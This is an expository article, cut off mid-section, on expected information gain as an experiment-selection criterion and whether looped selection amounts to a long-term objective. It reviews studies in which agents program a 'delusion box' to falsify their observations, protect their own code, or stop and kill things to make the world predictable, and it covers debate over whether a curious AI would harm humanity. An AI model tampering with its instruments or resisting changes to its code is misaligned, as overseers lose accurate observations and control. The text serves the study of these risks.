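# Expected information gain as an implicit long-term objective in AI experiment selection

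## How a predictor and an information score choose experiments

Expected information gain (EIG) measures how much an experiment should reduce uncertainty about an unknown quantity, on average. Researchers can calculate it before running an experiment, so it is useful for choosing between experiments. Statisticians have used it this way since the 1950s, and AI researchers have more recently built it into software that picks the next biological assay to consult or the next question in a clinical interview.

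Software of this kind has a predictor and a selector. The predictor only estimates how likely each theory is and how likely each result would be. The selector uses those probabilities to pick an experiment. When the two are connected to a laboratory and a store of past results and run repeatedly, they form a system that learns about the world by intervening in it.

The arrangement matters for AI safety because some researchers hope to avoid the dangers of goal-seeking machines by building powerful predictors, which have no aims and so cannot pursue the wrong ones. Science also requires choosing experiments, and always favouring the one expected to teach the most seems a safe way to do so. Its safety depends on whether the loop as a whole pursues a long-term objective and changes the world in the process, even though nobody gave any part of it a goal about the world. That depends on how the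 system works, so the details come first.

### Probabilities, entropy and the score

An experiment here is an intervention the system can choose, together with the measurement that follows it. Statisticians call this a design. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) write x for the experiment, y for its result and θ (theta) for the target, the unknown quantity of interest. In their medical example, θ is a patient's underlying condition, x is a diagnostic test and y is what the test shows. The target could also be a law of nature or a physical constant.

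The predictor starts from a prior, p(θ), which gives a probability to each possible value of the target. It also needs a likelihood, p(y | θ, x), the probability of seeing result y from experiment x if θ were the truth. When a result comes in, Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior:

p(θ | y, x) = p(θ) × p(y | θ, x) / p(y | x)

The denominator is the probability of the result averaged over all values of θ, with each value weighted by its prior probability. Each round's posterior becomes the prior for the next round.

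Entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, measures the spread of such a distribution as H = −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a certain outcome has none. A 90/10 split has about 0.47 bits, almost half the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

The information gain from a result is the entropy about θ before it minus the entropy after it. That difference can be negative. A surprising result that contradicts a favoured theory leaves the predictor less sure than it was. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, set out the properties of the average: weighted by the probability of each result, the gain never falls below zero, and it equals zero only when the result is statistically independent of θ. This average is the EIG:

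EIG(x) = H(θ) − average over y of H(θ | y, x)

An equivalent form swaps the roles of target and result:

EIG(x) = H(y | x) − average over θ of H(y | θ, x)

In this form, the score is the entropy of the outcome minus the entropy it would still have, on average, if θ were known. The two forms agree because each is the average logarithm of the same ratio, since p(y | θ, x) / p(y | x) equals p(θ | y, x) / p(θ) by Bayes' rule. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (Harikumar, Katt and colleagues, 2026) credits the outcome form to Houlsby and colleagues (2011). This form is often easier to use, since the outcome may be a plain yes or no while θ is a long list of parameters. It also shows that an experiment scores well when its result is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict for someone who knew θ. A fair coin toss unrelated to θ is hard to predict, but it scores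 zero because knowing θ would not help.

EIG is an expectation over the predictor's own probabilities, so it depends on the predictor as well as the experiment. If the predictor's likelihoods are wrong, the score will be wrong too, and looking at the score alone won't show the error.

The measure goes back to Dennis Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), which combined Shannon's entropy with a prior over the unknown parameters. Lindley applied the result to problems where the purpose of experimenting is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". The formula reflects that purpose, since it contains only probabilities of theories and of results. It has no term for the experiment's cost, its effect on the thing under study, or how people will use the answer. Anyone who wants to take these into account has to add them separately.

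### Two theories and two experiments

Suppose there are only two theories, each with a prior probability of 0.5, so the entropy about which is right is one bit. The laboratory can run either of two experiments. Experiment A comes out positive with probability 0.9 if theory 1 is true and 0.1 if theory 2 is true. Experiment B distinguishes the theories much less well, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

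If the laboratory runs A and gets a positive result, Bayes' rule gives theory 1 a posterior of (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9. The same calculation gives the posteriors in the other cases.

| Experiment and result | Probability of that result | Theory 1 afterwards | Theory 2 afterwards | Entropy left (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| A, negative | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
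| B, positive | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.97 |
| B, negative | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.97 |

Either result of A reduces the uncertainty about which theory is true from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so A's EIG is 0.53 bits. B leaves 0.97 bits, so its EIG is 0.03 bits. The outcome form gives the same answer for A. Positive and negative results are equally likely, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the outcome. If we knew which theory was true, the split would be 90/10 and the uncertainty would be 0.47 bits, which is again a difference of 0.53 bits.

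So A is worth about eighteen times as much as B by this standard, even though both test the same two theories and neither can decide between them for certain.

### One round of the loop

Each round has six steps: predict, score, choose, run, record and update. The predictor supplies the 50/50 prior and the four likelihoods. The selector uses these to calculate scores of 0.53 and 0.03, and chooses A. Suppose the laboratory runs A and gets a positive result. The loop then adds (A, positive) to its data, and the predictor raises the probability of theory 1 from 0.5 to 0.9.

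The experiments are then scored again with the updated probabilities. If the laboratory repeats A, the predictor now gives a positive result a probability of 0.82, and that result would raise the probability of theory 1 to about 0.99. A negative result, with probability 0.18, would put the theories back at 50/50 and raise the entropy from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, a negative gain of the kind described above. On average 0.26 bits would remain, so A now has an EIG of 0.21 bits. B's EIG has dropped to 0.01 bits. The selector picks A again, though the changed probabilities have reduced its EIG to less than half of what it was for the first run.

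In this routine, called one-step selection, the selector picks the next experiment with the highest EIG and ignores everything later. *Step-DAD* (Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the traditional approach to adaptive experimentation: fit the posterior to all the data so far, maximize the EIG of the next step, run that experiment, and repeat. A whole series of rounds is called a campaign.

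Outside toy examples, the scoring step takes a lot of computation because the selector has to average over results it has not seen, and each hypothetical result requires its own sum over the possible values of θ. The usual remedy is to draw many imaginary results from the model and, for each one, draw a fresh batch of parameter values to estimate how probable that result was. In *Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models*, Dinkel, Ana and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation for short lists of candidates by reusing the simulated draws and dropping weak candidates early. In one of their test cases, the target is a set of six tissue parameters in a computer model of a diseased lung. The candidate experiments are four ventilation protocols, each with a different pattern of air pressure, and the result is the air flow at the entrance to the airway.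 The protocols scored about 7.4, 4.5, 7.1 and 5.4 (the base of the logarithm sets the unit and does not affect the ranking), so the selector would choose the first by a narrow margin. The scores do not account for a patient's comfort or safety, which are protected only because the researchers filled the list with protocols similar to those in clinical use.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), from the company Edison Scientific, tested a version closer to laboratory science in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* They hid published results from drug tests on cancer cells, gene-editing screens and human genetic studies. Each test episode has one yes-or-no hypothesis, such as that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a certain cell line, and sixteen related experiments whose results the system can uncover one at a time. The predictor is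 Ibis0, a language model trained further under a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. A separate language model simulates results. To score a candidate experiment, the system simulates one result that supports the claim the experiment directly tests and one that does not, gets Ibis0's revised probability for the hypothesis after each, and weights the two by how likely the results are. It then uncovers the real result of the highest-scoring experiment.

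The first experiment chosen this way removed 0.155 bits of entropy on average, compared with 0.023 bits for a random choice. Language models prompted to name the best experiment, including much larger commercial ones, chose experiments that removed at most 0.062 bits. Ibis0 did no better than the others when prompted this way. Good probabilities helped only when a separate calculation turned them into scores and picked the experiment with the highest score, which suggests that the selector adds something beyond the predictor's output.

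The size of EIG selection's advantage depends on how it is measured. Igoe and colleagues measured information with a version of Ibis0 for every method, which favours a method that also selects with Ibis0. On a measure tied to the true answers, EIG selection needed roughly 30–40% fewer experiments than random choice to reach a given degree of confidence, but it beat a prompted commercial model only slightly. In the drug-test data, the best prompted model did about as well as EIG selection. Every result already existed, so choosing an experiment changed nothing in the world, unlike in a working laboratory.

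A selector can also be trained with EIG so that it need not calculate it at run time. Kriz and colleagues trained a language model on the game Twenty Questions and rewarded each question according to its EIG. They computed the reward with a separate model, which combined a fixed list of possible answers, all equally likely at the start, with a larger language model that judged how each answer would bear on the question. The trained model reasons briefly and asks its question without producing an explicit score. The skill carried over to new categories of object and to a benchmark of clinical dialogues. Because the criterion has shaped the policy through training, one has to infer it from the policy's behaviour rather than inspect or edit it in code.

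### The experiment generator in the Scientist AI proposal

The most direct attempt to combine a goal-free predictor with an information score is part of a safety proposal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues against building general-purpose AI agents and proposes a "Scientist AI" instead, a system that explains observations and answers questions but has no goals. It has a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to give the probability of an answer. Together they serve as the predictor. The paper also argues that such a system can design experiments, so scientific discovery does not need agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act in ways that earn reward.

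The research cycle that Bengio and colleagues describe is the loop above with the parts renamed. It uses data to infer a distribution over competing theories, uses that distribution to find informative experiments, and gets new data from those experiments. Finding the experiments is difficult because nobody can list and score every possible one. In chemistry, for example, *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of 10⁶⁰ feasible small molecules. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose training two more neural networks: an estimator that predicts an experiment's information gain from its description, and a generator that proposes experiments.

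The estimator learns from synthetic examples, and producing one takes three steps:

1. An exploratory version of the current generator samples a candidate experiment.
2. The Scientist AI samples a theory relevant to that experiment from its posterior over theories.
3. The Scientist AI samples a result, on the assumption that the theory is correct and that someone has carried out the experiment.

The Scientist AI then computes the probabilities in the EIG formula and uses the logarithm of their ratio as the estimator's training target. In the two-theory example, suppose the candidate is experiment A and the sampled theory is theory 1. Nine times in ten the sampled result is positive. Its probability is 0.9 under theory 1 and 0.5 overall, so the ratio is 1.8 and the base-2 logarithm is 0.85. One time in ten the result is negative, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, and the logarithm is −2.32. Either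 number alone is a poor estimate of the value of A, but their weighted average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53 bits. Theory 2 gives the same average by symmetry, so this is exactly the EIG. A network fitted by least squares to many such noisy targets learns their mean, so it learns the EIG without anyone computing the full average for any experiment. No laboratory experiment is run at this stage, because the model generates the candidate, the theory and the result.

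The estimator's output then serves as the reward for training the generator, which is a GFlowNet (generative flow network). An ordinary optimizer looks for the single candidate with the highest reward, while a GFlowNet learns to sample candidates with probability proportional to their reward. Jain and colleagues favor sampling because scientific rewards are usually proxies for something harder to measure. For example, the molecule estimated to bind best to a target protein may be toxic, and a varied set of good candidates is a hedge against that. For the experiment generator, Bengio and colleagues require only that the probability of sampling an experiment rise with its information gain. If the two were strictly proportional, the generator would propose experiment A about 95% of the time and B about 5%, whereas one-step selection would always propose A. Such sampling may also have some value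 as a safety measure, but the 2025 proposal uses a separate guardrail to protect against dangerous or unethical experiments. The Scientist AI estimates the probability that a proposed experiment will do harm, and the system blocks the experiment if the estimate is too high.

Humans perform or simulate the experiments that the generator samples, and their observations go into the data for the next cycle. This puts a person between the software and the world, though that person is carrying out the generator's proposal. The scheme is still a research plan, so it is unclear how much discretion the person would have in practice.

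None of the loop's parts has been given a goal for how the world should be. The predictor learns to explain a fixed body of data, the estimator learns to reproduce an average, and the generator learns to sample in line with it. The people running the experiments follow a protocol. Yet in every round the loop doses cells, heats samples or ventilates lungs, selecting each intervention by the same criterion, and earlier results affect later choices. Bengio and colleagues write that experiment design must guard against plans that tamper with the sources of information gain, and they suggest excluding such plans from the scope of the experiment. In a later statement of the programme, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) limit their guarantees to the predictor and acknowledge that someone could still use it as part of an agentic system.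 It remains open whether a loop like this one is already such a system. That depends on whether repeatedly choosing experiments by expected information gain amounts to a long-term objective, and whether those choices steer the world, in the sense of pushing it toward certain states from many different starting points.

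## What an information score prefers about the world

A self-driving car steers toward an address, reaching it from many starting points and taking another road if one is closed. The car also warms the air and wears down its tyres, but these are side effects, since it would take the same route if it gave off no heat. A traffic forecast might correctly predict where the car will be at noon without choosing anything.

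A system steers when it chooses actions because of the state of the world they lead to, and in doing so pushes the world toward some states from many starting points. To test whether a system chooses actions for this reason, one can change which action leads to the state and see whether the system changes its choice to match. A system can steer without having feelings or a written goal. Publishing a forecast can change what people do, but that counts as steering only if the effect on people influenced which forecast the system gave.

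The same test applies to the experiment loop. Suppose the selector picks an assay that destroys a tissue sample. The loss is a side effect if the selector would have picked the assay just as readily had the sample survived. Side effects can do as much damage as steering, but they are easier to remove. A technician can substitute a gentler assay that gives the same information, and the selector won't counteract the change, whereas a system that steered toward destroying the tissue would look for another way to do it.

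Saying that a score "prefers" one thing to another means here only that it assigns the first a higher number.

### Recovery and death score the same

Suppose a clinic has two theories of a disease, each with probability 0.5, and can try one of two treatments on the next patient, who will either recover or die. With treatment P, the probability of recovery is 0.9 under theory 1 and 0.5 under theory 2. With treatment Q, those are the probabilities of death. Averaged over the theories, the probability of death is 30% with P and 70% with Q.

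Both treatments have an EIG of 0.15 bits. For P, the two outcomes have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, which gives an outcome entropy of 0.88 bits. Knowing the right theory would reduce this to 0.73 bits on average. For Q, the probabilities are swapped, and both entropies are the same. A selector that uses only EIG would therefore rank P and Q equally.

This holds for any experiment. The formula multiplies the probability of each possible result by the entropy that would remain after it, then adds up the products. Swapping the names of the results while leaving the probabilities where they are changes only the order of the products, so the sum stays the same. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis that implements small working versions of several idealized learning agents, derives the same average log ratio in a more general setting, where the target is the whole environment and the agent receives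 a stream of observations. The names of the observations play no part there either. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, part of each observation is a number marked as reward, and swapping the high and low numbers would reverse what the system learns to do.

Some researchers have seen this neutrality as an advantage. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed an agent whose only aim is to explore its world completely, partly because such an agent needs no teacher to decide what to reward. The neutrality both helps and hurts safety, because an information score gives an agent no built-in reason to fill the world with any particular outcome or to prevent a terrible one.

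The argument assumes that the outcomes differ only in name. In a real clinic, a patient who dies cannot take the next test, so the outcome affects the scores of later experiments. This matters once a selector plans over several rounds.

### States that teach more

EIG is higher in some states of the world than in others, even though it doesn't account for what outcomes mean. Suppose a metal melts at 300°C according to one theory and at 400°C according to another, and the two theories are equally probable. The selector can set the furnace to any temperature and then look at the sample. Below 300°C both theories predict a solid, and above 400°C both predict a liquid, so looking provides no information. Between those temperatures the theories disagree, so one look shows which is right and provides one bit of information.

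Whether a furnace starts at 20°C, 200°C or 600°C, the selector will bring it to between 300°C and 400°C, where the theories predict different results. If the heating element breaks and a gas burner is available, it will choose the burner. This is steering by the definition above, even though the selector looks only one experiment ahead, because an experiment includes the intervention that sets it up. Relabelling "solid" and "liquid" would not change the selector's choices. Once it has the answer, temperatures in that range score no higher than any others.

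We can rank states of the world by V(s), the EIG of the best experiment available in state s. V is high where the theories predict different results and the instruments can detect the difference, and zero where the theories predict the same results or the instruments can't detect anything. For most questions in biology, a living cell culture has a higher V than a dead one, though the order may be reversed for a question about decay. States with a high V can also be the ones people want, but nothing in the formula ensures this.

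Steering a furnace for an afternoon is a small change. Whether the same ranking leads to larger and longer-lasting changes depends heavily on the target, θ, because θ determines which states are informative and for how long.

### A fixed law runs out

Suppose θ is one of 1,024 possible laws, all equally likely. The starting entropy is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. The gain in each round is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it, so when we add up the rounds the intermediate terms cancel:

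total gain = starting entropy − final entropy ≤ 10 bits

Entropy cannot go below zero, so a campaign that starts with 10 bits of entropy cannot gain more than 10 bits in total, however long or well designed it is. Ten yes-or-no experiments that each split the remaining theories in half would gain all 10 bits. Surprising results that increase the entropy along the way do not raise this limit.

The bound requires a finite starting entropy. Jan Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) cites a theorem by Tor Lattimore that the value of seeking information stays finite over an infinite future if the prior has finite entropy. There is no such limit on the information to be gained about a physical constant that could take any value in a continuous range, since there is always another decimal place to find. The gain per measurement still falls quickly. When estimating a coin's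 bias, each doubling of the number of flips adds only about half a bit, and the thousandth flip adds less than a thousandth of a bit.

Aslanides' thesis shows how an agent that maximizes expected information gain can lose its incentive to explore. The agent was placed in a maze on a 10-by-10 grid, where one tile dispensed a reward at random. In one version, the agent was uncertain only about where the dispenser was. There were at most 100 candidate locations, so it had under 7 bits to learn. Once it had found the dispenser, every action scored zero, and it wandered because it broke ties at random. After 200 steps it had visited 77% of the reachable tiles on average, with wide variation between runs. In the other version, the agent had separate uncertainty about every tile, so finding the dispenser gave it no information about the rest of the maze. That agent kept exploring and covered 99%.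 The maze and the score were the same in both versions, so the difference in coverage came from what the agent had to learn.

A selector that always takes the highest score will keep running experiments even when every score is tiny or zero, unless someone has added a stopping rule. Hybrid designs have one built in. BayesExp, which Leike describes, explores only while the expected information exceeds a threshold and otherwise pursues an ordinary reward. The agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) starts an exploratory expedition with a probability proportional to the information it expects to gain, so it explores less as there is less to learn.

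EIG can also be low when uncertainty is high. In *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, Michael Cohen points out that an agent can be very uncertain and still expect no future observation to change its beliefs. Aslanides gives the example of a theory that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No experiment before Tuesday can distinguish this from the theory that they stay green, so it adds to the entropy without raising any experiment's score. A loop that selects experiments by EIG can therefore run out of high-scoring experiments while much uncertainty remains.

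The ceiling also applies only to the target in question, and some people want systems that set their own targets. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) define a curious agent in a way that closely matches the experiment loop, and argue that current language-model agents mostly fall short of this definition. They also describe an open-ended form in which the agent comes up with the question too. A loop of that kind could finish learning one law and pick another, with more information to gain, so the ceiling on each question would not limit the total over the campaign.

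### Coin flips never run out

Suppose everyone agrees that a coin is fair. If θ is the law that governs the coin, a flip scores zero, because knowing the law does not help to predict the result. If θ also includes the result of every flip, someone who knew θ would know the result, so the flip scores one bit. The next flip also scores one bit, because its result is still unknown.

A campaign on the 1,024 laws can gain at most 10 bits. A campaign on coin flips gains one bit per flip, so it passes that total on the eleventh flip and can keep gaining. With a thousand coins and a thousand cameras, it gains a thousand bits per round. This target therefore ranks worlds higher the more random events the system can trigger and read in them, with no natural limit.

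Amayuelas and colleagues recount that early designs for curious software rewarded a program for surprise, measured by how badly its model predicted what it saw. A television showing static stays unpredictable, so the reward never falls and the program keeps watching. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. Later designs rewarded learning progress, the rate at which prediction errors shrink, or expected information gain about how the environment works. Under these designs, static earns no reward because watching it does not improve the model.

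Aslanides tested the difference by putting a tile that produced random observations next to where each agent started. Two agents that sought high-entropy observations stayed at the tile and explored almost nothing. The agent that sought information about its environment ignored the noise and explored normally. Leike notes that the two approaches are the same in a world without randomness. If every theory predicts exactly one result, the agent can be uncertain about a result only because it does not know which theory is right.

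Noise also attracts modern systems that use rougher measures of novelty. In a grid-world test in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent with a novelty bonus spent roughly two to four times as long in the room with the noisy television as an agent trained to reach a goal. The agent with the bonus visited 91% of the states, including the uninformative ones that the noise had added, while the other visited 36%. The noise had a smaller effect on the task itself, lowering the success rate by about 11% for the agent with the bonus and about 8% for the other.

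Exact EIG about a fixed law avoids this problem, but it is hard to compute outside small problems. The survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) says that information gain keeps agents away from merely random areas but remains difficult to estimate efficiently in hard tasks. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports the same difficulty in visual environments and robotics. Engineers therefore use substitutes, such as the disagreement among several trained models. If a substitute treats noise as ignorance, the noisy-TV problem returns, and a selector designed to seek information may partly seek randomness instead.

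One of Aslanides' results shows that an agent can appear to seek something its score does not measure. In the version of the maze with a single dispenser, the dispenser was the only source of randomness, so the entropy-seeking agents stayed there once they had found it. They collected more reward than the agent designed to collect reward, which Aslanides could not explain. An observer would have taken them for reward-seekers, but reward played no part in their score, and they would have had no reason to stay if someone had moved the randomness elsewhere.

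### Certainty about the present, and how to get it cheaply

Gaining information is different from being certain. Suppose a coin lies under a cup, and nobody knows which face is up. Lifting the cup gains one bit and leaves no uncertainty. Melting the coin also leaves no uncertainty about which face is up, since it no longer has faces. If a system is rewarded for certainty about the present state of the world, both actions initially earn the same reward. Melting earns more in the long run, because nobody can flip the coin again.

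| What the system gets credit for | Flipping a fair coin and reading it | Melting the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the law of the coin, already known | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Learning the result of every flip | 1 bit per flip, without end | 0 bits, and no more flips |
| Certainty about the present state | Full credit until the next unseen flip | Full credit permanently |

An objective of this last kind favours empty, frozen or simple worlds. A careless formula can also introduce it into a system. For a fixed target, "entropy before minus entropy after" gives the same answer as the outcome form of EIG, but the two differ when the experiment can change the target. Melting the covered coin reduces the entropy about its face from one bit to zero, so the before-and-after formula gives a gain of one bit although nobody has learned anything. The outcome form gives zero because there is no result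 to read.

Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, trained agents on several of these objectives in the same small worlds. Each agent saw only part of its surroundings and kept a running estimate of the rest. The "infogain" objective rewarded the agent for how much an observation sharpened its prediction of the current state. The "certainty" objective rewarded a sharp estimate however it came about. The "niche" objective rewarded the agent for staying among states it had already visited, which discouraged even predictable change. The paper's own method, IC2, combines the niche objective with a bonus for uncertain estimates to encourage exploration.

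In one world, coloured particles move around a room, and the agent can "tag" a particle to stop it permanently. The infogain agent found the particles and watched them, while the IC2 agent found and stopped them. In an arena from a shooting game, the infogain agent turned until a monster was close and then kept it in view, while the IC2 agent turned steadily and shot the monsters it met. The certainty agent also shot monsters, but less effectively. None of these agents received any reward for kills. The IC2 and certainty agents shot monsters because a dead monster is easier to predict than a live one.

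The infogain agent's tendency to watch monsters is an example of the noisy TV problem. Its target was the current state, which included the monsters' random movements, so each glance brought new information. That made it harmless to the monsters in these worlds, but the worlds offered few ways to interfere except by stopping things. An action that made monsters move more erratically might have scored well. Rhinehart and colleagues note that an infogain agent may cause chaotic events that it only partly understands, since it can gain information this way even while becoming less certain overall. They saw a hint of this in an agent that combined the infogain and niche objectives, which tended to pin a bouncing box against a wall without freezing it. They suspect that the box's remaining movement gave the agent more infogain reward.

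They also warn against using the niche-based objectives near living things without safeguards, because an agent might learn to trap or destroy them. In their introductory sketch, an agent seeking a predictable world finds a goat and then builds a fence around it.

### The delusion box

An agent that can alter the world can usually also alter its own instruments, which may be an easier way to get a high score. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) studied which agents would do this, using an imaginary device called the delusion box. All of the agent's observations of the world pass through the box. It leaves them unaltered at first, but the agent can program it to change them in any way.

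Their agents are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent. AIXI considers every computable environment and could not run on any real computer. A reward-seeking agent programs the box to show the maximum reward, and an agent whose goal is defined by its observations programs it to show that the goal has been achieved.

The prediction-seeking agent is a less obvious case, because scoring a point for each correct prediction of its next observation sounds like a harmless, scientific objective. Ring and Orseau argue that it will use the box too. Suppose that environments containing a box make up a tenth of the agent's prior probability, and that its actual environment has a prior of one in a million. A wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining probability, so the agent needs around three errors to conclude that it has a box but around twenty to work out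 exactly which world it lives in. It can then program the box to produce a constant stream of observations and never make another mistake, whereas learning more about the world would only lose it points. This agent chooses actions and gets credit for how well its predictions turn out afterwards. The predictor in the experiment loop chooses no actions, so it cannot improve its record by controlling what it observes.

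The knowledge-seeking agent has nearly the opposite objective. It tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can by some distant date. If it uses the box to write its own observations, every environment with a box could have produced them, so none of those environments, which together hold a tenth of the probability, is ruled out. To reduce that tenth toward one in a million, the agent needs observations from the outside world. Ring and Orseau conclude that it "will not consistently use" the box, which leaves room for occasional use.

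EIG gives the same answer more simply. A reading that the system wrote itself is equally probable under every theory of the outside world, so it carries no information about which theory is true and scores zero. This holds only if the predictor recognizes that the system wrote the reading. Otherwise, it will keep treating the altered readings as evidence.

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems with proofs. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent concerns an ideal version that already knows its environment, and they expect a learning version to behave similarly. Their agent also seeks high-entropy observations, as did the agents that Aslanides later trapped with noise. This does not matter in the deterministic worlds they consider, but an agent with the same objective and access to a source of real randomness might strongly prefer to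 keep observing the noise.

In the second half of the paper, the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. The knowledge-seeking agent does not, because it learns nothing from survival alone. It still has to keep its code intact to go on learning, so it becomes more cautious and protects itself, even though self-preservation was not a specified goal. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. They judge an agent by whether it does what its designers specified, and they do not consider what a knowledge-seeking agent would do to people who live in the environment it is studying.

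### Would a maximally curious AI keep humanity?

That question became a public dispute in 2023, when Elon Musk founded the AI company xAI and proposed making its AI "maximally curious" as a safety strategy. He argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would favour humanity because humanity is more interesting than its absence, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He thought this was better than programming in a morality, because someone would have to choose whose morality to use.

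Scott Alexander replied in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on Astral Codex Ten, that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies is seldom good for the flies. An AI might find suffering more interesting than flourishing, or want both so that it could compare them. It might learn what it wanted to know about human flourishing and move on, or decide that dissecting a few thousand people and simulating the rest was more efficient than leaving society intact. Alexander also doubted that training could instil the intended kind of curiosity. An AI rewarded for exploring jungles and icy moons might instead learn to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest to get if the solar system were empty. If its curiosity followed a formal measure of complexity, it might find random noise more interesting than humans.

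The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won't save humanity* quotes Musk's intuition that a "maximally curious AI is the safest AI". He still defended the idea in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would want to see where humanity goes, and that eliminating people would lose that information in exchange for a tiny increase in the number of robots. Patel objected that even if humans are more interesting than rocks, an AI might be able to make something more interesting from the same atoms. Musk answered that the robots would be copies of one another, and conceded that these were "only probabilities".

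In his commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that an AI could just make varied robots. He added that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". He also accused Musk of switching between two different aims, understanding the universe and observing interesting things, and of comparing humanity only with dull alternatives when a maximizer would consider all alternatives.

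The participants are mostly arguing about different objectives. Mowshowitz's "nowhere" and Alexander's empty solar system are very strong objections to an AI that seeks certainty about the present or future state, but weaker objections to one that maximizes EIG. An action that makes the answer certain in advance scores zero, because observing the result would reveal nothing new. On this point, Musk is right that destroying humanity would throw information away. The infogain agents that watched monsters and left them alive are weak evidence for the same point.

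Alexander's other objections do apply to EIG. If the target is a set of fixed laws about people, the supply of information is limited, and the AI will eventually have no reason to keep its subjects. Until then, the most informative experiment on a person need not be kind, because swapping the labels "recovery" and "death" doesn't change the score. If the target includes random events, the supply is unlimited, but a random-number generator yields more bits than a human being for less energy. Patel's objection also applies, because choosing the highest-scoring experiment means comparing humanity with everything else the AI could build and study.

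Musk's conclusion would follow more easily if the AI were trying to learn how humanity's future would unfold without interference. Experimenting on people would then spoil what it was studying, so it would have a reason to only observe. But someone would have to choose that target, and would choose it because they already cared what happened to people. Musk had hoped that curiosity would make that choice unnecessary.

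## When one-step choices add up to a long-term objective

A selector that looks only one experiment ahead can steer a furnace for an afternoon, as the melting-point example showed. To have a long-term objective, the loop would have to choose today's experiment partly for the sake of what it could learn next month. A short argument suggests that every loop driven by EIG already does something of the kind, although nobody told it to:

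1. In each round, the selector picks the experiment with the highest EIG about θ.
2. The data carry over, so each round starts from the probabilities that the last one produced.
3. By the chain rule of information theory, the expected gains of all the rounds add up to the information that the whole campaign gives about θ.
4. So the loop pursues the information that the whole campaign gives about θ.

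The premises can all be true of a real loop, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The conclusion is still nearly true in some settings, and a small change to the selector makes it true in others.

### The gains add up for any selector

By definition, a plain one-step selector satisfies the premise about selection. The experiment generator in the Scientist AI proposal satisfies it only roughly, because it samples experiments rather than always choosing the best one.

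The premise about data matters more, because the gains add up correctly only if each round's score takes the earlier results into account. If a laboratory wiped its records after every run, the selector would score experiment A from the two-theory example at 0.53 bits every time. Two runs would then seem to yield 1.06 bits, more than the one bit there is to learn. The target θ also has to stay the same, because if an experiment changes it, later results are about a different quantity.

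To derive the chain rule for two rounds, start with the probability of both results given θ, which factors into two parts:

p(y₁, y₂ | θ) = p(y₁ | θ) × p(y₂ | θ, y₁)

The overall probability p(y₁, y₂) factors in the same way. Dividing one by the other gives a product of two ratios, one for each round, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. EIG is the average of such a logarithm, so:

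EIG of both rounds = EIG of round 1 + average EIG of round 2 once y₁ is known

Each additional round adds a term to the sum. In the two-theory example, the first run of A has an EIG of 0.53 bits and the second 0.21 bits. Their total, 0.74 bits, equals the EIG of the two runs treated as a single experiment.

Shen and Huan (2021), in *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models*, prove that this makes two ways of rewarding a selector equivalent. One rewards it after every round for how far the result moved the probabilities, and the other rewards it only at the end, for how far the final probabilities are from the original ones. (Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio of new probabilities to old.) The two rewards can differ a lot in a single campaign. If A comes out positive and then negative, the probabilities move away from 50/50 and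 back again, so the round-by-round reward is 0.53 + 0.74 = 1.27 bits and the final reward is zero. If both runs agree, the round-by-round reward is 0.63 bits and the final reward is 0.90. When the cases are weighted by their probability, both rewards average 0.74 bits.

By the chain rule, the expected information gains from each round add up to the total however the experiments are chosen, even at random. But choosing the experiment with the largest expected gain each round can still lead to a smaller total than planning ahead, just as a hiker who always takes the steepest next step may end up on a foothill. The chain rule therefore shows that one-step selection serves the long-term objective only if maximizing each round's gain also maximizes the sum.

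### When the best next experiment is nearly good enough

One-step choices sometimes almost add up to a long-term objective. Suppose engineers must decide where to attach ten sensors to a bridge before any of them reports a reading. A one-step method picks the location with the highest expected information gain (EIG), then the location that would add the most information on average to what the first sensor provides, and so on.

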